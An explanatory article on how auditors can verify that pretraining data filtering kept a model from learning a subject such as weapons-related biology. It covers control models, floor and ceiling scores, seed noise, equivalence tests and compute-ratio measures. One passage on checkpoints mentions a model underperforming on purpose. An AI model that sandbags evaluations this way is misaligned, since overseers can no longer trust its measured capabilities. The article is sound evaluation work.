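# Reference models for checking that an AI model never learned something, when no earlier version exists

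## Why a model trained on filtered data has no earlier version to compare with

Data filtering is the removal of material about a chosen subject from an AI model's training data before training starts. Developers use it to keep a model from learning certain things, especially biology that could help someone build a weapon. Developers who filter usually want to say so, and eventually an auditor or regulator has to decide whether to believe them. The auditor or regulator can't use the natural check, which is to compare the model before and after the removal, because the material was removed before the model existed.

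### How a model learns, and two ways to keep it ignorant

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters, to predict what comes next in a text. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of making a model, a computer processes an enormous body of text as tokens (words and parts of words). After each batch, it adjusts the parameters to make the predictions slightly more accurate. Any information the model can give a user about viruses comes from text about viruses or is inferred from text about related subjects. Models of proteins and genomes learn in much the same way from biological sequences.

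Pretraining a large model can take weeks or months, and engineers save a copy of the parameters at intervals. Each copy, called a checkpoint, is a working model that anyone with the file can load and test.

A developer who wants a model to be ignorant of something can either remove the capability after pretraining or prevent it from developing. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*.

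In unlearning, the developer takes a model that already knows the subject and trains it further to damage that knowledge and as little else as possible. One such method, circuit breaking, pushes the model's internal activity on unwanted text away from the pattern that the text used to produce, while keeping its activity on harmless text the same. Often the knowledge is only hidden and can still be recovered. Maiwald and colleagues cite several studies in which a few hundred steps of further training brought it back.

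Filtering is the most common form of prevention. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training data to produce language models that lacked knowledge related to biological weapons. Their filter first searches every document for words on a list of technical terms. The stricter version removes every document that contains two or more of them. The other version sends those documents to a classifier, a small second model that estimates how likely each one is to deal with the unwanted subject. The developer then trains a model from scratch on what remains. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training, and its effect was hard to undo. After 10,000 steps of further training on the removed subject, the filtered models still scored below a model trained on the unfiltered data.

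The target domain is the subject the model should not know, and the retained domain is everything it should still know. The withheld data is whatever the filter removed, which is not quite the same as the text about the target domain. In the last stage of O'Brien and colleagues' training, the word list alone removed 9.36% of documents, while the word list and classifier together removed 4.96%. If the classifier was right, nearly half of what the word list removed at that stage was not about the target domain. Filters presumably also miss some text that is.

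### One score, with a checkpoint and without

A hypothetical company wants its models to know nothing about picking locks. It has ten million documents, 40,000 of them about the subject, and a test of 200 four-option multiple-choice questions.

The company trains Model U on all ten million documents and finishes in March. The March checkpoint answers 71% of the questions correctly. In April the company runs an unlearning procedure on it, and the score drops to 34%. For Model F, the company removes the 40,000 documents first and trains from scratch on the rest. Model F also scores 34%.

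An auditor who doubts the claim about Model U can load the March file, a pre-removal checkpoint, and compare it with the finished model. The two differ only in what the company did in April, so the unlearning procedure accounts for the 37-point difference between them, though the comparison doesn't show whether the knowledge is gone or only inaccessible. Model F has no such checkpoint. If filtering lowered its score by 37 points, that is the difference between Model F and a model trained without filtering, which the company never made.

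But if the company had built both models with the same size, settings and text, apart from those 40,000 documents, the March checkpoint of Model U could be compared with Model F too. It would be a control model, which is trained like the filtered model but with the withheld data left in. A control model is the best kind of reference model, which here means any model whose score helps interpret the filtered model's score.

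Researchers who study filtering, like O'Brien and colleagues, train such controls on purpose, but an auditor of a released model may well find that none exists. For example, the training data for Evo 2, a genome model, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. Maiwald and colleagues write that "we do not know" how Evo 2 would have performed without the filter. According to *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of O'Brien and colleagues' work from EleutherAI, the research group that co-led it, no model provider that reported filtering for safety had precisely measured and published the filter's effect on its model's capabilities.

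### Checkpoints from the filtered run

Model F's own checkpoints don't help, because none of them was trained on the withheld data. The checkpoint from halfway through the run had been trained on half of the filtered text, and the one from the first day on very little. Earlier checkpoints have learned less about every subject, including locks, back to the random starting parameters, which score about 25%. The auditor can't use any of them to find the score that Model F would have reached with the lock-picking documents.

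The same is true of other versions a developer may have kept. Some developers keep a copy without refusal training, the later stage that teaches a model to decline harmful requests, so that testers can see what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. This copy is useful because it keeps an auditor from mistaking a refusal for a lack of knowledge, but it went through the same filtered pretraining, so it can't serve as an unfiltered comparison.

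Old checkpoints have other uses. If a late checkpoint does much worse on a subject than an earlier one, the model may be underperforming on purpose. If the lock-picking score climbs during the run, either the filter let some of the withheld data through or the model is learning about locks from related text, such as text on mechanical engineering. But we can't tell from the checkpoints how much faster the score would have climbed with the withheld data included.

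An auditor should still ask whether training began from random parameters and whether the filter was on from the first token. If the developer started from an older, unfiltered model or turned the filter on partway through, the model did train on the subject. An early checkpoint might then be useful for comparison, but the claim that the model never saw the material would be false.

### Two claims that need different references

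People who say that a filter "worked" tend to conflate the claim that the model does not know the subject with the claim that filtering is the reason it does not know. Either claim can be true without the other, and an auditor needs a different reference for each.

Testing the first claim requires a floor, the score that a model without the knowledge would get on the same test. If the filtered model scores no higher than the floor, the test gives no evidence that it has the knowledge. Testing the second claim requires a ceiling, the score that the filtered model would have reached if its training had included the withheld data. If the ceiling is well above the filtered model's score, the filter made a difference, and the gap measures how much.

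Now go back to Model F and its 34%.

The same score of 34% supports different conclusions depending on the floor and ceiling. If the floor is 33% and the ceiling 70%, both claims hold. If the floor is 33% and the ceiling 36%, the model lacks the knowledge, but it would have learned little more with all 40,000 documents left in, perhaps because it is too small. If the floor is 25% and the ceiling 70%, the filter kept out most of the knowledge the company wanted to exclude, but the model still learned something about locks. The score is also imprecise, because with 200 questions the 95% margin from chance alone is six to seven points either way, so the true figure could lie between about 27% and 41%.

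The floor, meaning the score of a model that knows nothing, also needs investigation, because it can be higher than the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, a public four-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons. They had trained their models only until they could reach about 50% on that test, so a trick that requires no biology comes within about four points of a model trained on unfiltered data. A score of 34% on the raw test could belong to a model that knows a little biology, or to one that knows none and has partly learned to pick the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues dealt with this by discarding the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

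The floor also can't be taken for granted because a model can learn some of the target domain from the retained data, even if the filter is perfect. This matters because safety depends on what the model knows, not on what it was trained on. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with all viral proteins removed and tested how well they could predict the effects of mutations in viral proteins. The filtered models still got better at this as they got larger. Their improvement was about 36% of that of unfiltered models over the same range of sizes, though the uncertainty is wide (13% to 60%).

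The second claim fails in the same experiments. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of five sizes, and only the two largest did significantly worse at predicting viral mutations when viral proteins were missing from the training data. At the three smaller sizes, an auditor who had only the filtered model would have seen a poor score and might have attributed it to the filter, but there was no clear difference between the filtered and control models.

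The second claim, about why the model lacks dangerous knowledge, arguably matters little for a decision about one finished model, provided the model really does lack it. The reason becomes important once anybody relies on the filter as a safeguard. A developer who plans to use the same filter on a model ten times larger needs to know whether the present model lacks the knowledge because of the filter or because of its size, since only the filter will carry over.

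The ceiling also supports the first claim, as a positive control does in a laboratory test. A low score is evidence of ignorance only if a model with the knowledge would have scored high. If the questions are badly worded, or too hard for any model of that size, every model scores near the floor and the test can't distinguish those that have the knowledge from those that don't. A control model that scores 70% rules this out. Another knowledgeable model would too, which is one reason to use the weaker references below. Scores on the retained domain serve a related purpose, because a model that gets 34% on locks and 34% on everything else is weak in general.

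Auditors can't count on existing rules to provide a control model. The safety chapter of the European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists data filtering as an example of a safeguard and commits signatories to assessing how well their safeguards work, but its provisions on safeguards do not call for an unfiltered model to compare with. Its "safe reference model" is a model whose risk has already been accepted, which a developer may use to show that a new model is no more dangerous. Under the White House accord of September 2026, outside auditors assess whether a company's controls are working, but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) mentions no comparison model.

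### What can stand in for the missing version

A full control model is the most direct solution, but it requires a second training run, whereas filtering may use less than 1% of the compute of one run. The alternatives need less compute than a full control, but each has a drawback.

| Reference | What it is | What it helps to estimate | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full control model | Same size and method, with the withheld data included | Ceiling | A second full training run |
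| Smaller pair | Two small models, one filtered and one not | Ceiling, by extrapolation | Several small training runs |
| Data added later | A copy of the filtered model after further training on the withheld data | Ceiling, roughly | A shorter run and the withheld data |
| Removable module | A part of the model that holds the target knowledge and that the developer can take out | Ceiling, with the part in place | A decision before training starts |
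| Another developer's model | A comparable model with no such filter | Ceiling, loosely | Testing time |
| The audited model itself | Its behaviour on altered tests and under further training | Floor, in part | Testing time, and sometimes the parameters |
| The training data | Searches of the filtered text, and traces of markers planted before filtering | Neither score, only whether the model could have learned the subject from its data | Access to the data or the developer's records |

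## Training a control model that includes the withheld data

A control model should differ from the filtered model only in having trained on the withheld data. Nobody can follow that rule exactly, because removing documents from a fixed collection leaves less text to train on. The developer must either shorten the training or replace the removed text, and either choice affects the comparison.

*Deep Ignorance* is a good example because its design is unusually well documented. O'Brien and colleagues trained one baseline model on unfiltered data and several models on filtered data. All had 6.9 billion parameters and the architecture of Pythia 6.9B, an earlier open model. Each was trained on 500 billion tokens of general web text, then on 50 billion more in a second stage called annealing. Half of the annealing text came from the web, and the other half was mostly scientific papers, encyclopedia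 articles, and questions and instructions. The strong filter (the word list alone) covered both stages and removed 8.42% of documents in the first. The weak filter added the classifier, but only in annealing. The 2026 conference version of the paper keeps this design.

One such run took about five days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips. A $476,000 computing contract covered all the project's pretraining runs. A control for a frontier model would cost far more.

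### What the two runs must share

The control has to be the same size as the filtered model. A larger model learns more from the same text, so a larger control would exaggerate the filter's effect, and a smaller one would understate it. Training settings have to match for the same reason. EleutherAI states on the page for its baseline model, *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, that all the models had identical settings apart from the filter.

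The amount of training can be counted in steps (updates to the parameters), tokens or compute (arithmetic operations). For two models with the same architecture and batch size, matching one of these matches all three. If the models differ in size, matching steps or tokens doesn't match compute, since a larger model needs more operations per token. The counts can also diverge if the filter removes single tokens instead of whole documents, as in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026). If a developer leaves an unwanted token in the text but doesn't train the model to predict it, the filtered model processes as many tokens as the control but is trained to predict fewer of them. An auditor should ask which count the developer matched.

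If the developer just deletes the documents and trains once through the rest, the filtered model gets less training. The lock-picking company's Model F would lose 0.4% of its training, which is too little to notice. With the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance*, the loss would have been around 8%, and probably more, since documents with several technical terms tend to be long. The shorter training would make the filtered model slightly worse at everything, including biology, so the filter would look both more effective at removing biology knowledge and more damaging to other abilities than it is. The learning rate, which controls how far each batch moves the parameters, can add to the error. Developers usually lower it on a schedule that ends at the last planned step, so a run that uses up its text early stops while the rate is still too high.

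O'Brien and colleagues avoided this by running the filtered models slightly past one epoch (one full pass through the data), until they too had trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models therefore processed some harmless documents twice. A model generally learns less from repeated text than from new text, but with so little repetition the effect should be small.

Both runs also have to be long enough to avoid understating the filter's effect. Maiwald and colleagues trained every protein model for 150,000 steps on about 315 billion tokens, whatever its size or filter. In their 650-million-parameter models, the filter's effect on viral proteins was still growing at the last checkpoint. An auditor who stopped the control early to save money, then compared it with an equally early checkpoint of the filtered model, would underestimate that effect.

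The control's training data must not include the test questions and answers, because a control that has memorised them will set the ceiling too high. These are most likely to appear in the withheld data, so the risk is particularly high here. Maiwald and colleagues removed sequences closely related to their test sequences from the training data of all their models, including the unfiltered ones.

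Finally, the two runs will differ partly by chance even if they use the same seed, so the whole difference shouldn't be treated as the filter's effect. A seed is a number that fixes a program's random draws, which in pretraining determine the starting parameters and the order of the documents. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured how much the final loss varied within groups of five models with 300 million parameters. The standard deviation was 0.0082 when both the starting parameters and the order varied, 0.0076 when only the starting parameters did, and 0.0072 when only the order did. Either source of randomness alone therefore produced nearly as much variation as both together. A filter changes the order because every document after the first removed one moves up, so two runs with the same seed probably differ almost as much as two runs with different seeds.

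### What takes the place of the removed text

A filter for biological weapons content mostly removes scientific writing. If recipes and sports reports replace it, the filtered model trains on less science overall, which is partly why it answers questions about viruses less well than the control model. An auditor would then attribute the whole difference to the specific knowledge the filter removed, when some of it came from a weaker grasp of science in general.

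For the weak filter, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed annealing documents with others that contained words on the list but that the classifier had approved. This kept the share of scientific text about the same. But documents full of words about pathogens are close to the target domain, and if they teach some of what the filter took out, the gap between the filtered model and the baseline shrinks and the filter seems less effective than it is. O'Brien and colleagues describe this replacement only for the weak filter, so the strongly filtered model may have trained on less science than the baseline.

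The right replacement depends on what the auditor wants to know. An auditor who wants to learn what this developer's model would have known without the filter should train the control on whatever the developer would otherwise have used. If the question is instead what the withheld documents themselves contributed, the auditor should keep the share of science equal in both runs.

### Which later stages to repeat

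Using a control that has been through only the first stage of training might save money, but it can badly distort the comparison, as the scores that EleutherAI lists for each stage show. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the unfiltered model scored 63.0% after the first stage and 47.1% after annealing. The finished model with the weak filter scored 54.1%, so the filter seems to lower the score by nine points if the control is unannealed, whereas the filtered model is seven points ahead of the proper, annealed control. The unannealed control would also have understated the filter's effect in the target domain, giving 4.3 points instead of 9.0 on the version of WMDP-Bio without the easily guessed questions.

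The control model must be trained on the withheld data at every stage where the filter removed it. The later annealing stage made up only an eleventh of the training tokens, yet it raised the unfiltered model's score on that biology test by almost five points. A control with the withheld data restored only in the first stage would therefore underestimate the score a model could reach with all of that data.

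The *Deep Ignorance* models were not trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. Most released models are trained to do both, so a control for one of them needs the same training.

### Ruling out an unfamiliar test format

A filter can also lower a test score without removing the relevant knowledge. For example, a word list that removes biology papers will also remove biology exams, and the filtered model might do badly because it has had less practice with multiple-choice questions.

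To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the finished models further on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, after using the word list to remove any that might teach the target domain. If the format had been the problem, the filtered model should have gained more than the baseline. The baseline gained 2.07 points on the biology test and the weakly filtered model gained 1.96, so the gap of nearly ten points hardly changed. Both models had probably been trained enough on the format already, since the annealing text included 8.4 billion tokens from Flan, a large collection of instructions and questions.

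This is good evidence that the filtered model lacked knowledge and not just test-taking skill, although the check covered only the weak filter. The check also takes little compute, since the extra documents came to about 36 million tokens, less than 0.01% of what each model had trained on.

### What happened to general knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues used four tests of the retained domain. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and PIQA tests common sense about physical objects. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a description, and in LAMBADA, it predicts the last word of a passage.

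| Model | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered baseline | 44.9% | 76.4% | 47.1% | 55.8% | 56.1% |
| Weak filter | 44.8% | 76.9% | 54.1% | 55.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 43.2% | 75.7% | 47.3% | 55.9% | 55.5% |

The weakly filtered model scored higher than the baseline on average. Almost all of the gain comes from LAMBADA, whose scores are erratic, so it doesn't show that removing biology improves a model. The further training on multiple-choice documents raised LAMBADA scores by eight to ten points, and O'Brien and colleagues report the unfiltered baseline's score as 47.1% in one table and 51.9% in another. Without LAMBADA, the weakly filtered model's average is 0.1 points above the baseline's, and the strongly filtered model's is 0.8 points below it.

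The strong filter's largest loss is 1.7 points on MMLU. Some of this may be intended, because MMLU includes virology. O'Brien and colleagues therefore also scored the 53 subjects unrelated to biology separately from high-school and college biology. An auditor should ask for a similar split, since a filter is most likely to damage the harmless subjects closest to the target domain.

### Anthropic's paired models

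In August 2025, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published a second study with proper controls, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They used a classifier to score documents for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, removed those above a threshold, and trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. To give both data sets the same number of documents without having to repeat any, they replaced the removed documents with new ones from a larger pool. This also matches the number of tokens only if the removed documents were of average length.

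On multiple-choice questions from WMDP, the larger test that includes WMDP-Bio, the unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered one 30.8%. Chance is 25%, so filtering removed 2.9 of the unfiltered model's 8.7 points above chance, which Chen and colleagues report as a 33% reduction. They found no significant drop in general knowledge, harmless chemistry and biology, prose or code. Results in mathematics were noisier, and scores fell at some filtering thresholds and rose at others.

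The result is in the same direction as that of *Deep Ignorance*, but it is much weaker evidence about what filtering can do. The ceiling was only 33.7%, so a filter had little knowledge to prevent, and some of those 8.7 points may come from questions that a model can answer by guessing cleverly. The headline figure also comes from one of several thresholds, and picking a favourable result from several noisy ones tends to exaggerate the effect. One of the study's other filters, which combined two classifiers, slightly raised the score on weapons questions. Chen and colleagues suggest this happened because the documents they used to evaluate their classifiers differed too much from real training text, but it could also be chance variation between training runs.

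### How large a gap has to be

Two runs of the same recipe with different seeds end with different scores. This seed noise makes it uncertain how much the filter contributed to the gap between the filtered model and the control, but it doesn't cast doubt on what the filtered model's own score shows it can do.

Most studies can't measure seed noise, because they train one model per condition. Maiwald and colleagues, who did this, say it lowers their confidence in the differences between models. *SPICE* (2026), a study of distributed pretraining, also uses a single seed and notes that other recent studies do the same because of the cost.

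The error bars that studies report usually cover the luck of which questions are on the test, not the variation between training runs. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) trained one language-model design twice with different seeds. The losses differed by 0.013 (95% interval 0.005 to 0.021), which is significant by the usual standard even though the two runs used the same recipe. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between runs was about twice the sampling error of a 1,000-question test, but those runs were fine-tuning (short further training of a finished model), so the ratio may not hold for pretraining.

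If σ is the standard deviation between runs of one recipe, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. A gap has to exceed about 2.8σ before chance would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. The test questions add their own error. If s is the standard error of the gap from the questions alone, the threshold becomes

1.96 × √(2σ² + s²).

For the 868 questions in O'Brien and colleagues' biology test, s is about 2.3 points. If σ were one point, the gap would need to exceed 5.3 points, and it was nine. Seed noise could explain a gap that large only if σ were around 2.8 points or more, which seems unlikely. Four models with different combinations of the two filters all scored between 34% and 37%, against 43% for the baseline. A fifth, with a much looser filter, scored 38%. However, there was only one baseline, so an unusual baseline run would shift every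 comparison.

Chen and colleagues' gap is less certain. They give each score an error of ±0.4 points but don't explain what it covers. If it covers only variation from the questions and σ is one point, the threshold is close to three points, about the size of their gap.

Whether one point is a reasonable guess for σ depends on the test. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated the last tenth of one run on three different sets of data. MMLU scores varied by 0.2 points between the three, but scores on a test of common sense varied by 1.7. Full runs from different seeds would presumably vary more.

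The threshold is easier to estimate for loss. With the standard deviation of 0.0082 found in the 300-million-parameter models above, a gap should exceed about 0.023 nats. Maiwald and colleagues' broadest filter raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.161 nats in their 650-million-parameter models, about seven times that threshold. Seed noise may differ between protein and text models, but it would have to be several times larger to explain this increase.

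The best remedy is to train several controls. *ReScraper* (2026) trained five small models on each of two collections of web text. The worst model from one collection beat the best from the other, so there is little doubt about which collection was better. The paper repeated runs only at its smallest model size, which it describes as common practice. Repeated runs of small models can also show how often training goes wrong. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) trained 45 models with up to 410 million parameters and found that most behaved consistently, with a few outliers.

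An auditor with only one control can roughly estimate the noise from that model's saved checkpoints. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained 20 one-billion-parameter models, varying only the starting parameters in ten and only the data order in the other ten. Tests whose scores varied more between seeds also varied more between the last few checkpoints of a single run. The correlation was strong (R² of 0.82 and 0.86), so an auditor can use the checkpoints to identify noisy tests without training more models. But the checkpoints don't give the exact size of σ, and I would not rely on them for a gap near the threshold.

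### Showing that nothing else was lost

Developers who filter training data usually also claim that the model is just as good at everything else. The evidence is usually a test that found no significant difference, which is weak support because a small test can miss a real difference.

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The developer first declares a margin, the largest acceptable loss, and then has to show that the true difference is smaller. The standard method uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out that the filtered model is worse by more than the margin and one to rule out that it is better by more than the margin. Both tests pass at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

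Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, works out how many questions this takes. If d is the share of questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, and m is the margin, then an 80% chance of passing when the models really are equal requires about

n = 6.18 × d / m².

Singh studied compressed models, which are smaller copies of an original. On MMLU, a copy and its original typically disagreed on 14% of questions, so a margin of two points requires 2,164 questions and a margin of one point requires 8,656. Two models trained separately will probably disagree more often. If they disagreed on 30% of questions, a margin of two points would require about 4,600 questions and a margin of one point about 18,500, more than the roughly 14,000 that MMLU contains.

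*Deep Ignorance* reports no observed degradation but does not include an equivalence test. A rough calculation from its MMLU scores, treating the two models' answers as independent, gives a 90% interval from 1.1 points worse to 0.9 points better for the weak filter, and from 2.7 to 0.7 points worse for the strong filter. Only the weak filter's interval falls within an equivalence margin of two points. Neither interval accounts for seed noise.

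Maiwald and colleagues ran an equivalence test on 3,000 non-viral proteins and found that the filtered and unfiltered models' losses were equivalent within 0.02 nats. This is much better evidence than failing to find a difference, and the margin is small compared with the 0.161-nat difference on viral proteins. But the test accounts only for chance variation among proteins. With one training seed per model, it shows that these particular models are alike but can't show that the filter would be harmless in a new run.

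The choice of margin can decide the result. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, five of ten pairs of models counted as equivalent at a margin of 0.02, and all ten did at 0.03. A developer who picks the margin after seeing the scores can nearly always pass, so an auditor should get the margin in writing before the test.

### The control model has the dangerous knowledge

A control model is awkward to make for a safety audit because it has to be trained on the material the developer wanted to keep out. Someone has to assemble the withheld data, train on it and then guard or delete the resulting model, and outsiders can seldom repeat the work. Maiwald and colleagues released neither their models nor the withheld data. O'Brien and colleagues released their unfiltered baseline, which was weaker than other open models of its size, but not the documents they had removed. They could release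 the baseline partly because they studied a proxy, WMDP-Bio, which covers biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless. A developer can also test the same kind of filter on an entirely harmless subject, where a control poses no danger and outsiders can check everything. Whether the result applies to the dangerous subject then depends on how similar the two subjects are. A filter that works on lock-picking may fail on virology if much more can be learned from the remaining text about viruses than about locks.

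## Measuring the difference in units of training compute

A control model lets an auditor measure how much worse the filtered model predicts text about the target domain. In Maiwald and colleagues' protein models, the difference was 0.161 nats, well beyond the variation between random seeds, but it isn't obvious whether 0.161 nats is a large difference.

Loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2.5 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 8%. Loss falls quickly at first, while the model learns easy things such as which words are common, then more and more slowly. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues note in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) that a model needs far less data and compute to get from a loss of 10 to 9 than from 3 to 2. The same gap in loss can therefore correspond to a little missing training or a lot.

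Researchers can instead measure how much compute an unfiltered control model needed to reach the filtered model's loss. If the control reached that loss after 11% of its training, the compute ratio is 0.11. Some report the inverse, a slowdown, which here is about 9-fold.

### A worked example

Suppose the lock-picking company trains several unfiltered models with different amounts of compute, and their loss on text about locks follows

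L(c) = 2.0 + 0.5 × c^(−0.15),

where c is the share of the full training compute. The 2.0 is loss that no amount of training removes, because nobody can predict text perfectly. At full compute the loss is 2.5.

If the filtered Model F ends with a loss of 2.7, the matching share of compute is

c = (0.7 / 0.5)^(−1/0.15) ≈ 0.11,

which is a 9-fold slowdown. If Model F ends at 3.0, c is about 0.01 and the slowdown is 100-fold. So a gap two and a half times as wide means about eleven times the slowdown. Equal gaps don't mean equal amounts of compute either. Going from 2.5 to 2.7 corresponds to a 9-fold difference in compute, but going from 2.8 to 3.0 corresponds to only a 4-fold difference.

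The conversion also magnifies noise. A chance difference of 0.023 nats, the seed-noise threshold from the 300-million-parameter text models, would move the 9-fold slowdown to between about 8-fold and 12-fold.

### Reading the ratio from one training run

The cheapest way to get the curve is to test the control repeatedly while it trains. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, do this and define the compute ratio as

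CR = L⁻¹(filtered model's loss) / L⁻¹(control's final loss),

where L⁻¹ converts a loss on the target domain into the number of training steps at which the control reached it. A ratio of 1 means that the filter made no difference to the loss. A ratio near 0 means that the filtered model is about where the control was at the start.

They tested each control about 100 times at equal intervals and fitted the curve

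L(s) = A × (s + s₀)^(−α),

where s is the number of steps and A, s₀ and α are constants, fitted separately for each subject. Solving for s gives L⁻¹(ℓ) = (A/ℓ)^(1/α) − s₀. For models below two billion parameters, they pooled three control runs with different seeds into one curve.

If an auditor already has a control, this takes almost no extra work. The developer only needs to have tested the control on the target domain during training, or to have kept enough checkpoints to test it afterwards.

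With 100 equally spaced tests, the method can't measure slowdowns of more than 100-fold, because the first test comes at 1% of training. In Roland and colleagues' larger experiments, the learning rate was still rising for the first 2% of steps, so the earliest measurements are unreliable. Their error bars include variation between seeds of the model they compare with the control, but not uncertainty in the control's own curve, so the true uncertainty is larger than the bars show.

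Differences unrelated to filtering can also change the ratio. Roland and colleagues trained two models with 200 million parameters on all the data, without filtering. Each parameter update used data from a mix of subjects in the first model and from only one subject in the second. Measured against the first, the second had a compute ratio of 0.76 on the specialist subjects. This was a single pair of runs, but it shows why an auditor shouldn't treat a ratio of 0.76 as evidence of filtering without checking that both runs batched their data in the same way.

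### Using a series of finished models

Rathi and Radford trained a series of unfiltered models of different sizes, each to the end of its own schedule. They plotted final loss against compute on logarithmic axes and joined neighbouring models with straight lines. They then found the point on this curve with the same loss as the filtered model, and divided the compute at that point by the filtered model's compute to get the ratio.

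Training a series of models takes more compute than training only the largest, but not several times more. Developers usually lengthen training in proportion to model size, so compute grows with the square of size. On that assumption, Rathi and Radford's five smaller models, which range from 61 million to 1.03 billion parameters, together took about 42% as much compute as their largest model, which has 1.8 billion.

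The two methods can give different results for the same filtered model, because a checkpoint from 10% of the way through a long run is not equivalent to a model fully trained with 10% of the compute. The loss drops when the learning rate falls at the end of a run. Roland and colleagues held the rate constant until the last 10% of steps, so most points on their curve come from checkpoints saved before this drop, whereas the filtered model they place on the curve had completed its training.

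Suppose that in the lock-picking example every checkpoint has a loss 0.05 nats higher than a finished model with the same compute. A filtered loss of 2.7 then matches the checkpoint at 17% of the run instead of 11%, so the filter looks weaker than it is. Roland and colleagues' formula corrects for this because it also uses the fitted curve to convert the control's final loss to a number of steps, instead of using the actual number. In this example it overcorrects slightly and gives a ratio of 0.09 instead of 0.11.

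A single run also uses one large model throughout, while a series uses smaller models for smaller compute budgets. On a small budget, a smaller model trained for longer would reach a lower loss than a large model stopped very early, so the series will tend to give larger slowdowns. Neither method is wrong, but an auditor shouldn't compare a ratio from one with a ratio from the other.

### How far to trust a fitted curve

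Small errors in the curve can cause large errors in the slowdown. Suppose the exponent in the lock-picking example were 0.10 instead of 0.15. Both curves give a loss of 2.5 at full compute, and at half compute they differ by only 0.02 nats, which is within seed noise. But a filtered loss of 2.7 would mean a 29-fold slowdown instead of 9-fold, and a loss of 3.0 would mean about 1,000-fold instead of 100-fold.

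The result also depends on the form of the curve. Roland et al. and Shilov et al. both fit curves without a constant term like the 2.0 above. This lets them convert any loss into compute, but it also implies that enough training would make text perfectly predictable. If the company fitted such a curve to exact measurements at 10% and 100% of compute, it would still correctly get 9-fold for a loss of 2.7. For a loss of 3.0, which is outside the measured range, it would get 200-fold instead of 100-fold.

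So an auditor should ask for unfiltered models with losses both above and below the filtered model's. Shilov and colleagues removed biology from models trained on Wikipedia and compared them with four unfiltered models of 34 to 254 million parameters, whose training compute spans a 56-fold range. The filtered models did as well on biology as an unfiltered model trained with 4% to 5% of the compute. That 20- to 25-fold slowdown falls within the range. The slowdown for their own method, which confines biology to a removable part of the model, was about 100-fold, which is outside the range and relied on extrapolation.

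Their results also show how the same unit can measure how much a filter harms a model's other knowledge. The weaker filter removed only biology articles, while the stricter one also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. On biology, the two filtered models matched unfiltered models trained with 95% and 96% less compute, so the stricter filter added almost nothing. On the neighbouring subjects, the loss was equivalent to training with 7% less compute for the weaker filter and 67% less for the stricter one. On general knowledge, both filtered models improved by the equivalent of 10% and 15% more compute, because general text replaced the removed articles.

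### The 7,000-fold slowdown for medicine

Rathi and Radford found the largest slowdown in these studies. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their definition of medicine covered symptoms, treatments, drugs, human physiology and virology, but not psychiatry or public health.

They compared filtering whole documents with two ways of filtering single tokens. In masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but doesn't learn to predict them, while in removal it doesn't read them either. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, document filtering produced a slowdown of about 30-fold, and token removal produced one of about 7,000-fold.

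Much of this difference probably comes from medical passages in documents about something else. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but about 77% contained at least one medical token, so a document filter would leave some medical content in most documents. It would also remove a lot of non-medical text, since only about half of the tokens in the flagged documents were medical.

The 30-fold slowdown is better supported than the 7,000-fold one. If compute grows with the square of model size, an unfiltered model with one thirtieth of the largest model's compute would have about 330 million parameters. The series includes models with 224 and 521 million parameters, so the 30-fold figure is an interpolation. A model with one 7,000th of the compute would have about 22 million parameters, but the smallest in the series has 61 million. From there to the largest model, at 1.8 billion,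 compute grows only about 870- to 890-fold, so the 7,000-fold figure is well outside the range of the series.

Rathi and Radford's appendix describes the calculation as interpolation but doesn't give the compute of each unfiltered model. Their list of architectures includes a 13-million-parameter model, which they used to build weak classifiers. If they also trained it as an unfiltered baseline, the range would be nearly 20,000-fold and would include the estimate of 7,000. Otherwise the estimate depends on extending the curve by a further factor of eight, and an auditor should read it as "more than about 900". Training a 20-million-parameter baseline would close the gap and need less than 0.02% of the largest model's compute.

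Besides the loss, exam scores are also good evidence that the filtered models had learned little medicine. Rathi and Radford first trained the models on about 122,000 question-and-answer examples, so that an unfamiliar format wouldn't lower their scores. This raised accuracy on similar questions from 23% to 66%. On two sets of medical exam questions, MedMCQA and MedQA-USMLE, the filtered models still scored near chance. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and didn't affect scores in subjects further from medicine.

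Another AI model graded written answers to health questions and marked them correct up to 20 times less often for models trained with token filtering than for the unfiltered model. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the model trained with token removal described a cold as a lack of heat.

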